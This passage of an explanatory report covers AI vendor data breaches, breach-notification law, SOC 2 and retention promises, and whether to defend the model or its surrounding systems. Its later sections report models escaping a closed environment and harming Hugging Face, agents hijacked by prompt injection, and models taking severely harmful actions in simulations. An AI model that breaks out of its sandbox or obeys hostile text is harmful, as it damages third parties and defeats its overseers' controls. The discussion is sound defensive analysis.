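| Fireworks, Notion | 24 October 2026 (probable) | 6 November | 13 days | 9 November | 3 days |

Each row has caveats. Mixpanel told OpenAI about its investigation before it handed over the data, but neither company has said when. SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users' account data* (2025) gives 8 November as the day Mixpanel detected the incident, which would make OpenAI's wait a day longer. Fireworks first contacted Notion on 2 November, but only about test data. If Notion's transcripts were stolen in the early October intrusion, its wait was 31 days.

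Other customers waited different lengths of time to be notified. According to BeyondMachines, Salesforce said it had notified all affected organisations directly, but Zscaler heard later than Cloudflare. Fireworks told customers about the second intrusion on 9 November, 16 days after it happened, according to the Bloomberg report in Claims Journal.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets separate deadlines for vendors and their customers. A vendor that handles personal data for a customer must report a breach to that customer "without undue delay", with no fixed number of hours. The customer then normally has 72 hours to tell the regulator, and must also tell the people affected if the breach puts them at high risk. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the 72-hour deadline to 96 hours.

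In the United States, deadlines for reporting a breach vary by state. California requires a company that holds personal data on behalf of its owner to notify the owner immediately after discovering a breach. Since January 2026, the owner has had 30 days to tell residents, or longer if it needs to establish the scope of the breach. Texas allows 60 days. Companies listed on US stock markets must also tell investors within four business days of concluding that an incident is material, meaning important to someone deciding whether to invest.

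Whether a company has met such a deadline can depend on the date it is counted from. Uber gave notice on 10 November, which was 32 days after its provider's warning (9 October, according to CyberSec24) but 28 days after Uber's investigation confirmed the access to its data (13 October, according to Reuters).

These laws concern personal data. An API key for a language model identifies a company's account, not a person, so its theft alone may not create any duty to notify. A customer that gives a vendor keys therefore has to make notification a contractual duty. A useful clause sets a deadline in hours, covers suspected as well as proven theft, and names credentials. It also sets a second deadline for handing over the affected data and the access records, because a warning alone does not show whose information is missing. Small customers can rarely negotiate such terms with a large vendor,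 so they have more reason to limit what they give it.

Fast warnings are often incomplete, as Notion found when Fireworks revised its account of what the thief had taken. A fast warning is still worthwhile for stolen keys, because replacing a safe key does little harm compared with a day of fraudulent charges. Falsely warning thousands of people that their personal data was stolen does more harm, so a vendor can reasonably report the keys at once and the personal data a few days later.

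### What do a SOC 2 report and "zero data retention" cover?

Buyers often ask a vendor for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on the vendor's controls, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every report covers security, and the vendor can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of its processing. A Type 1 report assesses the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months.

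A Type 2 report is good evidence that, for example, the vendor closes the accounts of employees who leave. But the vendor defines the system that the accountant examines, and may leave out research machines, a new product or its own suppliers' controls. The second Fireworks intrusion came through a cloud company that hosted development machines, the kind of place a buyer should look for in the system description. The report also lists controls that customers must operate themselves, but few buyers read that part.

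David suggests asking what an AI vendor holds and what else it can reach. A customer cannot learn this from a SOC 2 report or a vendor questionnaire, because the answer depends on the permissions that customer granted. Salesloft had passed Zscaler's questionnaire, and Salesloft's *Trust Center* now lists annual outside audits and penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in. These are worth having, but a buyer cannot learn from them how much of its Salesforce account a Drift token can read.

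Newer AI certificates also have gaps. According to Vuksan, AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents, requires checks on the model provider but on no other vendor. Vuksan, whose company sells malware scanning for model files, also says the standard makes such scanning optional. The first gap matters more here because most of the vendors in these cases did not provide a model.

Fireworks' promise of "zero data retention" seems to have held. 杨 reports that it applied by default to the service for running models, a toolkit for training them and a component called Nexus, and that Fireworks found no evidence that prompts or outputs had leaked. The thieves took billing records, datasets, unfinished models and stored keys, none of which the promise covered.

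Even where the promise applies, an intruder inside the provider's systems might read requests as they pass through. The promise also doesn't cover the customer's own traces or any copies the customer sends to a monitoring firm. A buyer needs to know which products the promise covers, what exceptions the contract allows, and where else the same text is stored.

### Ordinary security first, or the model as well?

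Many security vendors argue that little of the budget should go to the model. The Hacker News article claims that "almost none of the risk lives in the model" and recommends reviewing each agent's identity, permissions, connections and activity. Vuksan argues more carefully that a model's training and instructions influence what it tries to do, while the systems around it limit what it can achieve. He was writing about a platform NVIDIA launched in September 2026. It runs each agent in a closed environment and enforces the rules from outside, so a misled agent can't switch them off.

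Both sources have products to sell, but there are good reasons for their view. A network restriction like Okta's rejects an unapproved address every time, while a model will sometimes follow a malicious instruction. A company can also limit what its own tokens can access this week, but it can't retrain someone else's model. Limiting a token's access also reduces the damage whether an attacker steals the token or uses an email to mislead the agent that holds it.

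Kraishan adds that much routine security work is still undone. After correcting for the scanner's errors, Kraishan estimates that 6.8% of the tool servers examined were exposed to a network without adequate protection. The main causes were unsafe settings copied from common templates, so the templates' developers could fix many servers at once by making the safe setting the default.

The opposing argument starts with agents that need wide permissions to be useful, such as Microsoft's Copilot. An agent that pays invoices must be able to send money, and if it accepts a forged invoice, it will make the wrong payment using a valid credential from an approved address. Most of the controls above would not detect anything unusual.

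Barriers around a model also fail. In the July escape, OpenAI had deliberately weakened the models' refusal to carry out cyberattacks, which left the closed environment as the main defence. Vuksan concludes that such environments need better inspection of incoming software. But the same facts also support building restraint into the models themselves, because once the models had found a flaw in the barrier, nothing else could have protected Hugging Face.

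OWASP's guidance supports both sides in part. Its 2025 list of risks for applications built on language models ranks prompt injection first and the supply chain third, based on experts' judgement, not a count of losses. Yet much of its advice on prompt injection is about securing the system around the model, for example by giving the application only the access it needs and requiring a person to approve risky actions. Its entry on "excessive agency" also recommends removing tools and permissions that the task doesn't require.

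A model's robustness is also hard to judge. In January 2025, NIST's AI safety institute reported that the best existing attack hijacked an agent in 11% of its tests, while a new attack designed for the agent's model succeeded in 81%. That model is long out of date, but a good score against known attacks still doesn't show that a model will resist new ones. Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident showed that training helps, but even the newer models took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, a failure rate that would be unacceptable in a password check.

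The urgency of model robustness depends on which organisation is funding the work. Only a model's developer, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, can train it to resist manipulation, and the staff who do this are mostly separate from those who manage access tokens. For developers, the two tasks are equally urgent and compete little for resources.

A company that buys access to a model should first ask whether a stranger's text can reach an agent that can do serious damage without anyone's approval. If it can't, as with a tool that only sorts the company's own documents, the company should spend its money on ordinary security. If it can, the cheapest improvement is usually to remove a permission or add an approval step. For an agent like Copilot, which would be useless with much less access, the company should also compare how well different models resist hostile text, and repeat the comparison whenever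 the vendor changes the model.
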